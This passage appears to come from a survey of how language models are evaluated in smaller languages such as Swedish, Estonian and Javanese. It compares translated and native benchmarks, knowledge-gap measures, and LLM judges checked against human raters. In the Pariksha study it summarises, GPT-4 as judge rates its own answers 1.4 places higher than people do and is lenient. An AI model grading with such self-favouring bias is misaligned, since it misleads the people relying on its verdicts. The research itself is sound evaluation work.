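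For Skolprov, adding the translated MMLU score to size and Belebele raises R-squared from 0.856 to 0.984. The value of d is 1.06, so among models of the same size with the same Belebele score, one that scores a point higher on translated MMLU tends to score about a point higher on Skolprov.

Adding any variable, even a random one, to such an equation raises R-squared a little, so Thellmann and colleagues used three checks. They tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. They drew 5,000 random samples from the 29 models, allowing repeats, to see how much d varied. They also refitted the equations with each of the 17 model families, such as Llama, left out in turn.

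They called a result robust if it passed every check, and marginal if the improvement was significant with all 29 models but failed another check. They called it null if there was no significant improvement and the range for d included zero.

| Native test | R² without translated score | R² with it | Rise | Share of the unexplained variation removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 0.128 | 89% | Robust |
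| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 0.890 | 0.965 | 0.076 | 69% | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 0.041 | 62% | Robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.024 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 0.818 | 0.877 | 0.059 | 32% | Marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.009 | 18% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.035 | 5% | Null |

The fifth column comes from the researchers' partial correlations and is easier to compare across tests than the rise. For instance, the rise is larger for SwedishFacts than for Exam-ET only because the first equation left much more unexplained for SwedishFacts.

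The two marginal results, Estonian and Danish, have different causes. The Estonian part of INCLUDE has only 224 questions, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the result loses significance without the Qwen models. The Danish result loses significance without the Qwen, Llama or Cohere models. Size and Belebele already account for 95% of the variation in Danish scores, which leaves little for the translated test to add. Translated MMLU still ranks models much as the Danish citizenship questions do, with a tau of 0.82, even though the result is marginal.

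### How well the controls work

Size is an imperfect measure of a model's general strength. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that extracted a general ability score from many benchmarks and found that size accounted for only 25% of the variation in that score. Belebele helps, but it is a reading test with the answers in the passages, so it is a poor measure of how many facts a model has learned. Part of the translated test's apparent contribution could still be general knowledge that would show up equally well in English.

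Thellmann and colleagues checked this by adding each model's score on the English version of the same MMLU questions to both equations. The translated score still significantly improved the prediction for all seven native tests except SwedishFacts. For Skolprov, the rise was 0.105, only slightly smaller than before. A model's Swedish MMLU score thus helps predict its performance on Swedish exams beyond what its English score, size and Belebele score can predict. This is the best answer so far to the claim that strong models simply do well on every test.

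It isn't a complete answer, because the English, translated and Belebele scores are closely related, and 29 models is a small sample for separating their effects. Thellmann and colleagues therefore don't claim that the remainder is due purely to language. Also, scores on one test can predict scores on another well even if the two tests measure different things.

### Local content or open answers?

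Thellmann and colleagues think a translated test works best when the native test covers similar subjects, and less well as the native test becomes more local. Skolprov and SwedishFacts, at the two ends of the range, fit this account, but the tests in between fit it less well. NRK-Quiz has a robust result although 86% of its questions are culturally sensitive, while the Estonian part of INCLUDE has a marginal one with only 17%. Across the six multiple-choice tests, the trend isn't statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that the share of sensitive questions doesn't determine the outcome, and prefer to explain it by overlap in content. But they could only match subjects roughly, and three of the sources had no subject labels.

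Much therefore depends on SwedishFacts, which is the most local test and the only one in which models have to write their own answers. Thellmann and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of these two differences, though they point out that the Danish test is almost as local, uses multiple choice and also gained little from the translated score.

The MultiLoKo results make it more likely that the format changed the order of the models. Its local and translated questions both required written answers, and the models kept the same order. In the Norwegian and Danish pairs, both tests used multiple choice, and tau was above 0.8 despite the local content. The order changed substantially only when a multiple-choice test was used to predict results on a written one. SwedishFacts is also the only test for which model size and Belebele scores explain little, as expected if some capable models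 lose points for the form of their answers. Giving the same models a multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would help show whether the format is responsible.

The study didn't find that the translated test helps with Swedish facts, but it didn't rule that out either. The estimate of d for SwedishFacts is 0.14, with a range from −0.10 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with an effect as large as the Danish one (0.31). When the researchers added the English scores, the range was entirely above zero, although the main test remained non-significant (p = 0.092).

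### Models trained on local text

None of the 29 models was built for just one of the five languages, although such models are the likeliest to change rank. Lillepalu and Alumäe's results include a good example, a small Llama model that the EstLLM project trained further on Estonian:

| Model | Estonian school exams | Estonian trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2% | 38.5% |
| The same model after Estonian training | 57.5% | 58.6% |
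| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 42.6% |

The trivia questions come from a board game and are mostly about Estonia. Lillepalu and Alumäe's Estonian model scores 16 points below Gemma on the exams and 16 points above it on the trivia. Both tests are native, so translation doesn't explain the reversal. But model rankings on translated MMLU closely match those on the exams (tau = 0.88), so Gemma would probably rank above the Estonian model there too. A developer who relied on translated MMLU would see little benefit from the Estonian training.

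*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) found that, in five languages, models trained on machine-translated text scored much higher on standard multilingual benchmarks than models trained on native text. Those scores alone don't show whether the models trained on translated text would also do better on native questions about local culture. Agreement across 29 general models doesn't guarantee the right choice between two models with different training text, which is the choice buyers face when comparing Sahabat-AI or SEA-LION with a general model of similar size.

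### Repeating the study in Indonesia

The main study used DeepL for all its translations, covered only five European languages, and tested no commercial models. Its figures can't be carried over to Javanese, where translations may be worse and models have seen far less text. Poor translations would add errors to the translated scores and could lower the agreement even on subjects such as medicine, while human translators might raise it.

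Much of the material for an Indonesian version already exists. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) compares local exam questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese with 2,850 MMLU questions translated into each language with Google Translate. Belebele also covers Indonesian, so a team could use the same two equations.

Translated and native test scores could also be compared for Javanese and Sundanese. IndoMMLU has about 1,000 exam questions for each, and Belebele covers both, so a team would mainly need a translated MMLU that fluent speakers had checked. Madurese would be harder, because it has only 295 exam questions and Belebele doesn't cover it. IndoMMLU has 199 questions on Minangkabau culture, fewer than the 224 that left the Estonian INCLUDE result uncertain, so someone would first have to write several hundred more.

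## Experiments that separate language skill from local knowledge

A wrong answer to a Javanese question about a Javanese wedding can come from weak Javanese or from ignorance of the custom. Developers need to know which, because Javanese text on any subject could improve a model's reading, while only text about the custom could teach it the custom. To separate the two, researchers ask two kinds of question in two languages. Each cell below lists what a correct answer requires:

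| Question | Asked in English | Asked in Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| General: how many sides does a hexagon have? | English and geometry | Javanese and geometry |
| Local: what does the groom crush with his foot at a Javanese wedding? | English and the custom | Javanese and the custom |

The general questions show how much accuracy a model loses when it switches from English to Javanese. If it loses less on the local questions, it probably recalls local facts more easily in Javanese.

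Recall can depend on language because models often fail to carry facts from one language to another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all Persian mentions of certain subjects from a model's training text, so the model could learn about them only in English. Its transfer score on Persian questions about these subjects was 39.9%, not far above the 26% the researchers took as the floor. Facts that appear mainly in Javanese text may be just as hard for a model to recall in English.

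### Asking about Indonesia in Indonesian

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, used a similar design that included Indonesian and Sundanese. They took 500 everyday questions about each place from the existing BLEnD test and paired them with matching questions about the United States, such as the age when children start preschool. Across eight models, scores on questions about Indonesia were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. Yet three of the smaller models were generally weaker in Indonesian, scoring 9 to 15 points lower than in English on MMLU, so better reading can't explain the advantage on local questions.

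Part of the 15.7 points may come from grading. The models wrote short answers, and the accepted English answers were translated from Indonesian, so they may have left out some correct English wordings. The advantage also shrank or disappeared in languages with less text. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed no benefit from Sundanese on questions about West Java.

Other comparisons conflict. The strongest models in MultiLoKo did better in the local language, and the larger models that Permadi and colleagues tested on ID-MoCQA scored one to three points higher in Indonesian than in English. In *CulturALL* (2026), which covers 14 languages, translating the questions into English lowered accuracy from about 44.5% to 36.4%. But in *MyCulture* (2025), which covers Malaysian culture, models did worse with instructions in Malay than in English or Chinese. Malay and Indonesian are so similar that this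 result may also be relevant to Indonesia.

### The three gaps in The Masked Advantage

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, argue that such studies disagree because a raw score combines language skill with access to local knowledge, and the two can affect the score in opposite directions. They tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages, none of them a language of Indonesia: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Dutch, French, Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Nepali, Persian, Polish and Telugu.

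The general questions are the 2,058 in Global MMLU that annotators had labelled culturally agnostic. The local questions come from INCLUDE and from exam collections in Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Hindi and Korean. There are about 1,000 each for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Korean, but only 75 for Polish and 73 for Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions into English, and native speakers rated the translations. The team kept only well-translated questions that required local knowledge. Each local question, translated or not, began by naming the country.

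To compare questions of different difficulty, the researchers borrowed a model from school testing called item response theory. In its simplest form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The left side is called the log-odds. It is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. Each question has one difficulty, which is the same in both languages, while each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. The researchers then calculate three gaps for each model and language:

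- global gap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on general questions in English
- local gap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on local questions in English
- knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

A negative global gap means the model is better at English. A positive knowledge gap means that switching to the local language lowers the model's scores less on local questions than on general ones, or raises them more.

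### An invented example

Suppose an invented model has these scores, and all questions of the same type are equally difficult:

| Questions | English | Javanese | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | 60% | 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98 |
| Local | 55% | 50% | 0.00 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

In Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, the model recalls Javanese customs better in Javanese than in English, but its poor Javanese lowers its score. By raw score, it does better on questions about these customs in English (55%) than in Javanese (50%). Switching to Javanese lowers its log-odds by 0.20 on these local questions and by 0.98 on general ones, which gives a knowledge gap of −0.20 − (−0.98) = +0.78. If Javanese had hurt the model as much on local questions as on general ones, its log-odds on local questions would have fallen from 0.20 to −0.78, which corresponds to a score of 31%.

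### Results by language, model and origin

No model had a positive global gap in any language in the main results. The average global gap was −0.79, enough to lower a score from 70% in English to about 51%. Local gaps varied, with the highest averages in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs.

| Resource level | Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
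|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

These levels differ from the classes of Joshi and colleagues, who put Indonesian one class below Dutch, so Indonesian would probably belong in level 2 here.

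The four commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) performed only slightly worse on general questions when the language switched from English. In most cases, they answered local questions better in the local language than in English. Larger open models also tended to have larger local gaps, especially in the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families. Knowledge gaps generally grew with model size too, but less steadily, and in the Qwen 3.5 family they peaked at around 9 billion parameters.

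Models did particularly well in the language of the place where their developers work:

| Developers and language | Models | Local gap | Local gap, other models | Knowledge gap | Knowledge gap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Chinese | 6 | +1.07 | +0.28 | +1.44 | +0.74 |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 2 | +0.82 | −0.12 | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| France, French | 3 | +0.70 | +0.38 | +1.05 | +0.75 |
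| Europe, four European languages | 2 | +0.23 | +0.05 | +0.64 | +0.64 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to regional training. Contamination could produce the same pattern, because a Chinese developer is more likely than a French one to have collected web pages containing Chinese exam questions.

The study also includes five models that developers had adapted to one language each. All five did better on local questions in that language than in English. Compared with general models, the two Greek models and the Polish one had larger knowledge gaps, while the Persian and Arabic models had gaps that were 0.16 smaller. Further training on a language can therefore improve a model's reading without improving its access to local facts. The same could be true of Sahabat-AI, though nobody has run this experiment in Javanese or Sundanese.

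### If the two versions aren't equally hard

The calculation assumes that a question is equally hard in both languages. If every Javanese version were harder by c, the log-odds would be ability − (difficulty + c), which equals (ability − c) − difficulty, so the program can't distinguish harder questions from a model that is weaker in Javanese.

School testers look for such questions by comparing people of equal ability who take the test in different languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains why this is difficult with language models. The same models take both versions, and changing the language also changes their general performance, so there is no independent way to match their ability.

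Translation is a serious problem for the knowledge gap because the general questions were translated from English into the local language, while the local questions were translated into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the global gap and raises the local gap, and both changes increase the knowledge gap. Contamination has the same effect if a model has trained on the original wording. Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions, but Zhang and colleagues used the Global MMLU translations as they were.

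Translation probably can't explain the whole result. The average knowledge gap over the 13 languages is about 0.75. To produce all of it, translation would have to lower scores by about 0.375 in each direction, or nine points for a model that scores around 50%. By comparison, correcting the Spanish MMLU questions raised GPT-4's score by less than three points.

A second assumption is that poor language skill lowers the log-odds equally on easy and hard questions. Another invented model can interpret every English question but only 60% of the Javanese ones. In both languages, it has the knowledge to answer 70% of the general questions and 30% of the local ones. When it can't interpret a question or lacks the knowledge to answer it, it picks one of four options at random.

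| Questions | English | Javanese | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 77.5% | 56.5% | −0.98 |
| Local | 47.5% | 38.5% | −0.37 |

The invented model's knowledge gap is +0.61, although its factual knowledge is defined to be the same in both languages. The local questions are harder, so its score on them can fall less before reaching the score for guessing. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, but this one would have passed.

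The positive local gaps are therefore better evidence than the knowledge gaps, because guessing can shrink a loss but can't turn it into a gain. Scores were higher in the local language than in English for Chinese and French, and in most of the commercial models' results. Only harder English versions or contamination could undermine that finding. The case for a hidden advantage is much weaker for Telugu and Nepali, whose average local gaps are negative. A better design would have people write half the general questions and half the local ones in each language before translating them, so that the effects of translation would roughly cancel out.

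Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's weaker performance in a local language is often due to limited language skill, not missing cultural knowledge. But even an accurate knowledge gap shows only which language gives better access to local facts. A model that recalled a few customs in Javanese and almost none in English would have a large knowledge gap even though it knew little about Java.

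Two other explanations concern how models answer. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) suggests that answers in a weaker language may vary more. If a model gives 1992 as the year of an event in one language, its answers in another may scatter around 1992 instead of centring on a different year. Asking only once would make this variation look like missing knowledge. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) finds that the language of a question can also change which culture a model assumes. Naming the country in the question reduces this problem. An Indonesian version of the experiment would need to name the province, because a question in Javanese points to Java and adding "in Indonesia" would not give questions in other languages the same context.

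### Supplying the missing text

A more direct test for missing knowledge keeps the language the same and gives the model relevant text. Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026), in *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, ran this test with IndoCulture, the test of customs in eleven provinces. They downloaded articles from 151 Indonesian journals in subjects such as anthropology and religion, and used Sailor2 20B, a Southeast Asian model, to extract statements about Indonesian culture. The extraction reduced 212 million tokens to 15 million, divided into about 102,000 entries.

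For each question, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model under test writes a passage that might answer the question. The passage may be wrong, because it serves only as a search query.
2. A program converts the passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the 20 most similar entries.
3. The model answers the original question with those entries in its prompt.

The researchers did not retrain the models. They also repeated the test after adding Indonesian Wikipedia to the collection:

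| Model | No added text | Journals | Journals and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs v3 7B Chat | 60.6% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| Sailor2 8B | 64.2% | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| Sailor2 8B Chat | 70.5% | 73.9% | 77.2% |
| Sailor2 20B Chat | 75.4% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| SEA-LION v4 32B | 70.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |

With both sources, the best model correctly answered about a quarter of the questions it had previously missed. The questions and most of the added text were in Indonesian, so poor Indonesian can't have been the main cause of the errors it corrected. But the models had already trained on Wikipedia, and supplying it still helped, so some of the missing knowledge was probably in the training data and the models failed to recall it. Adding text to the prompt can correct errors caused by failed recall as well as those caused by a real gap in knowledge.

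Adding journals raised scores by only 0.3 to 1.5 points over using Wikipedia alone, but journals can contain local detail that Wikipedia lacks. For example, one journal article describes the Betawi version of *geplak*, a sweet made with rice and coconut, while the Wikipedia article describes the coconut sweet of that name from Bantul, near Yogyakarta. A program that searches by similarity could easily retrieve the description from the wrong region.

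Added knowledge may not explain all of the gain. Without added text, the conversational version of Sailor2 8B led the basic version by six points, but with the journals the two were almost level. The basic version may have benefited partly from a prompt that made the task clearer. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would test this, but Kartiyasa and colleagues did not try it. They also give no results by province, so it isn't clear whether the journals help with West Sumatra as much as with Bali.

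The same approach can measure language skill instead. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) describes giving a model an article in the language under test, asking questions about it in English, and subtracting the score the model gets without the article from the score it gets with it. If a Javanese article raised the score less than an English version did, the model would probably be worse at reading Javanese than English.

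### Grammar that a model can't state

Asking a model what it can do is unreliable. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, but then translated an Acehnese sentence about a child's first day at school. It did the same with Buginese. Translating a sentence is easier than writing one, so the translations don't strictly contradict the answers, but a developer who relied on the answers would underestimate the model.

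In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured this kind of difference for grammar, using 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. One sentence in each pair is correct, and the other has a single wrong ending, as in "the points system acts" and "the points system act". In the direct test, a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. In the stated test, it must reply with the number of the correct sentence. Guessing scores 50% on both. They define the inarticulate gap as the direct score minus the stated score.

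The gap varied widely among the largest conversational models in six families. It was 22 points for Llama 3 8B, while Gemma 4 31B did six points better when asked. For Gemma 3, Chen and Jumelet also compared languages with different amounts of web text:

| Gemma 3, conversational versions | Most text (7 languages) | Least text (36 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 points | 3.5 points |
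| Gap, 27 billion parameters | 3.8 points | 4.7 points |
| Direct score, 27 billion parameters | 95.2% | 61.7% |

Chen and Jumelet explain that the gap looks small in low-resource languages because the direct score is already close to chance. Chance is 50%, so a model with a direct score of 95% can lose 45 points, while one with 62% can lose only 12. The larger Gemma model loses about 8% of its above-chance score in the languages with the most text and about 40% in those with the least. A small gap in Madurese would therefore not be evidence that a model can state most of the grammar it has learned.

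The direct test can also underestimate a model. Introducing each sentence with a line in the same language, such as the German for "this is a sentence in German", raised the average score of the largest conversational models from 78.3% to 80.6%. The gains were greatest in low-resource languages.

The lowest group includes ancient languages such as Hittite and Gothic, so it isn't a close match for living languages such as Madurese. The test also has no Indonesian sentences, since its pairs depend on verbs that change with their subjects and Indonesian verbs don't. A Javanese version could use register instead, pairing a consistently polite sentence with one that has a misplaced casual word, but native speakers would have to confirm that the second sentence sounds wrong.

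## Human raters and automatic graders

A model can pass a multiple-choice exam and still write poor Sundanese or give useless advice. To check for this, testers have to grade answers that the model writes itself. A program can compare each answer with a reference answer, native speakers can rate it, or a second language model, called a judge, can rate it. Judges are fast and cheap, but their ratings are useful only if they resemble those of competent people.

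### At home or in hospital

Exact matching gives a point only if the answer is identical to the reference. A milder score measures how many words the two share:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose a question asks where Siti gave birth, and the reference answer is *di rumah*, "at home":

| Answer | Meaning | Exact match | Overlap | Contains the reference |
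|---|---|---|---|---|
| *di rumah* | at home | 1 | 1.0 | yes |
| *di rumahnya* | at her home | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| *di kediamannya* | at her residence | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| *di rumah sakit* | in hospital | 0 | 0.8 | yes |

The suffix *-nya* means "her" here, and *rumah sakit*, literally "sick house", is a hospital. The wrong answer has a higher overlap than two of the correct ones. Aji and Cohn's looser rule, which accepts any answer containing the reference, would accept the hospital and reject the residence. A program could remove *-nya* before comparing, but some words, such as *tanya* ("ask"), end in those letters without having the suffix.

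Local languages have variant spellings. Aji and colleagues list *apa* and *opo* for "what" in Eastern Javanese, and *beureum* and *berem* for "red" in a Sundanese dialect. In *ASR Under Noise* (2025), a study of speech recognition, a program wrote the Javanese word *dipunpanggihaken* as *dipun panggihaken*, and the added space counts as an error.

Scoring programs also contain rules made for English. A common one deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the" before comparing texts. Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues point out in *IndoNutriQA* (2026) that in Indonesian, this rule removes the "A" from "vitamin A".

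One test has 911 questions and answers based on 120 nutrition reports from Indonesian hospitals. Nutritionists wrote the reference answers, which are typically about 30 words long, so two people would rarely word one identically. On the 137 questions used to compare models, GPT-4o gave two answers identical to the reference. After seeing five solved examples, it gave ten, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from one to 23. Five examples can't teach a model clinical nutrition, so the models probably learned mainly how the nutritionists phrase their answers.

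Llama also had a higher word overlap than GPT-4o (56% against 50%, a difference within the margin of error). But GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the commercial models higher, so the choice of grading method can change which model looks best.

### Pariksha: 90,990 ratings by people

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 90,990 ratings by people with 30,330 by GPT-4. The ratings covered answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question asks why a woman's parents pay for the birth of her first child. The human raters worked on smartphones for Karya, an Indian company that employs people from rural and marginalised communities.

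In the pairwise task, raters saw two answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. In the direct task, they graded a single answer for its language, its quality and whether it contained invented claims. Three people did each task. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which applies the chance correction for exam scores to the share of verdicts that agree:

| Task and questions | People with each other | GPT-4 with people |
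|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Over all pairwise questions, human raters agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.54. If the three verdicts are equally common, this means that two people agree about 69% of the time. GPT-4's kappa was 0.49, but this is slightly inflated relative to the human figure because the researchers compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three people, which is more consistent than one person's.

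GPT-4 did worst when grading a single answer about local culture. It tended to give higher scores than people did and missed grammatical mistakes. When people thought both answers in a pair contained invented claims, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It also ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did.

GPT-4 agreed with people more on the overall ranking of models than on individual verdicts. Kendall's tau between their rankings averaged 0.76 for pairwise comparisons and 0.65 for direct ratings. In Marathi, GPT-4 often disagreed with people about individual pairs, yet tau was 0.82, presumably because many of the errors cancelled out. In Bengali, tau was only 0.66 for pairwise comparisons and 0.43 for direct ratings.

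Automatic graders aren't necessarily better in languages with more text. Bengali, like Indonesian, is in class 3 of the resource classification by Joshi and colleagues, but it had the lowest agreement on rankings. Gujarati, in class 1, had the highest agreement in the pairwise task. The resource classes were therefore not a reliable guide to which of the two languages needed more checking.

Despite the large number of ratings, each language has only 20 questions, and a model would have to beat a rival on 15 of them before chance became an unlikely explanation. Using three raters makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't make up for the small number of questions. Karya paid 10 rupees for a task of about five minutes, so 90,990 ratings would cost about 910,000 rupees (roughly $11,000) and take about 7,600 hours.

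### Samiksha: health questions from the community

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) gave local communities more say over the test itself, called Samiksha. They interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work in health, four of which had already deployed chatbots. They used the interviews to choose eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and to set the criteria for a good answer.

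Fifteen native speakers wrote 810 questions, 270 each in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One was whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Another came from a woman whose family expects a second child and who hopes to avoid another Caesarean. Such questions have no single correct answer, so the team wrote no reference answers. Instead, 23 native speakers rated three models' answers on whether they were clear, helpful and complete without being wordy, and whether they seemed accurate. The raters also compared the answers in pairs.

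GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model that was also one of the three under test, served as judges on the same tasks. All the raters ranked Llama 3.1 405B last. People ranked Qwen3 above Sarvam-M, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M higher. The judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's but 0.40 with each other's, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that either is right.

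The 0.13 correlation depends on more than the judges' quality. If a judge gives almost every answer the same score, the correlation will be low even if the judge identifies the worst answers. The analysis also doesn't measure how well the human raters agree with each other, so it is unclear how high the correlation could have been. The raters weren't medical experts and told the researchers that accuracy was hard to assess, so a disagreement about accuracy doesn't show that the judge was wrong. Their judgments that an answer is unclear or unhelpful are more reliable.

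One organisation favoured reassuring answers, even if slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also thought a chatbot should first ask for missing details, which this test couldn't reward because each model had to answer straight away.

Writers earned 10 rupees per question and raters 20 rupees per task. If one person did each task, 810 questions and 4,860 ratings would cost about 105,000 rupees, or $1,200. That estimate excludes training, supervision and the time of the organisations, which took part without pay. Still, 270 questions in one language would keep the margin of error on a win rate to about 6 points, so a similar test in Sundanese looks affordable.

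### A judge in an Indonesian hospital test

Fatyanosa and colleagues provide a rare check of a judge in Indonesian. A dietitian and two of the nutritionists who had written the reference answers rated 50 model answers from 1 to 5, as did GPT-4o-mini. The figures below are kappas that give partial credit for similar ratings:

| Criterion | Two experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
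| Factual accuracy | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Clinical safety | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Fatyanosa and colleagues conclude that the judge is unreliable on safety. It was also too lenient, with safety scores well above the experts' consensus. But the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.16, which suggests a more basic problem, that they had no shared standard of safety. Their average safety scores differed by as much as 1.72 points on the five-point scale, and no judge can agree closely with people who disagree this much. The experts would need clearer instructions, with examples of dangerous advice, before a better judge could help.

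Automatic grading missed serious mistakes despite good agreement on factual accuracy. One answer described a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record contained no earlier weights. The judge gave it 4 for factual accuracy and 5 for safety. The judge had only the reference answer, so it couldn't check the claim against the patient's record. In other answers, the model misread a standard abbreviation, taking the S for *solusi* ("solution") instead of signs and symptoms. The experts noticed this error, but none of the automatic scores reflected it.

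The experts also disputed up to five of the 50 reference answers, including one whose nutrient percentages didn't add up to 100. A judge that follows a flawed reference will mark down a better answer.

### Judges in smaller languages

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared judges in English, Spanish and Basque. Their human-scored test, FLASK, has 2,000 items, each with scores from three people. These are the correlations between the judges' scores and the human ones:

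| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| M-Prometheus, an open model trained as a judge | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All three judges did worse in Basque than in English, but GPT-5.2 did slightly better in Basque than in Spanish, even though Spanish has far more text. The human scores are for the English originals, which the researchers machine-translated, so translation errors may explain part of the drop. Since no model wrote its answers in Basque, the test also doesn't measure whether a judge notices bad Basque, which is an important part of its work.

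Training a model specifically to judge answers can make its ratings agree less with people's. In one study, further training a 70-billion-parameter Basque model on ratings produced by GPT models improved its results on a test made in the same way, but its correlation with human raters on the Basque version of FLASK fell from 0.42 to 0.34. Another table in the study gives 0.37 for the model before this training, which would make the drop smaller. With more training, the model gave the top score to more and more answers.

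Many researchers use LLM judges in small languages without such a check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known correct labels in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight papers have no check, and three of those cover low-resource languages, including Indonesian in one paper. Ten of the 33 use only GPT models as judges.

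The survey also cites a study by Fu and Liu in which judges' consistency across 25 languages averaged a kappa of about 0.3. Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. In another surveyed paper, automatic scores of summaries matched human judgements less well in Indonesian and Chinese than in English.

A language model judge can work well on a narrow task in a Southeast Asian language. In *VIVID* (2026), GPT-4.1's grades for explanations of Vietnamese idioms agreed closely with those of native speakers (a kappa of 0.79). This was the best result from four prompts tried on 200 idioms, so it may be somewhat optimistic. It also may not carry over to Javanese or Buginese, which have much less text online than Vietnamese.

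### The same question twice

A judge should give the same verdict when two answers swap places. In Pariksha, both GPT-4 and people did so more than 90% of the time. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a small version of Qwen 2.5 that runs on an ordinary computer, and it kept its verdict only 63% of the time in English and 67% in Hindi. With ten reference answers per language, the difference between the languages means little, but both rates are too low for uses where individual verdicts matter.

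Long lists are harder to judge consistently than pairs. In a study by Devine that the survey describes, GPT-4 ranked seven answers five times, each time in a new order. Only 8% of the top-ranked answers kept the same rank in all five rounds. Running each comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties would remove some of this noise. It wouldn't correct a judge that consistently picks the wrong answer, so even a consistent judge's verdicts still need to be compared with people's.

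The survey recommends making that comparison in every language the judge will grade and reporting the uncertainty for each. It also recommends using several judges and describing the human raters' language skills and expertise. Simple comparisons with a reference are still useful alongside a judge because they can reveal an answer in the wrong language variety, such as Indonesian when the user wanted Javanese.

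Both Indian teams favour having automatic judges do most of the ranking and people check the results. Their findings suggest that people should grade answers to cultural questions and risky health advice. For a Sundanese chatbot, native speakers could compare pairs of answers for language and usefulness, while doctors who know the region rate medical accuracy.

### Chatbots in actual use

There appear to be no published evaluations of how well chatbots answer real users in Indonesia's local languages, and no comparable studies from elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The Indonesian nutrition reports are real hospital documents, but in the experiment the models answered eight standard questions about them rather than questions from patients or staff. Votes on Chatbot Arena come from real users, but those users are visiting a site for comparing models.

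The closest evidence comes from Samiksha, which also shows why realistic questions are hard to use. Hamna and colleagues had 260 questions from chatbot logs translated into each of the three Indian languages, then left all of them out of the evaluation. Many made little sense without the rest of the conversation, and some referred to medicines or government schemes that don't apply in other regions. One user asked how to take "the shadow pill". The questions people invented for the test were clearer but usually less urgent than real ones.

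One of the organisations had a chatbot that health workers hardly used because they preferred to ask colleagues or search the web. Grading the chatbot's answers would not have uncovered this, even if every answer had received a perfect score.

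## Open, regional and commercial models on the same tests

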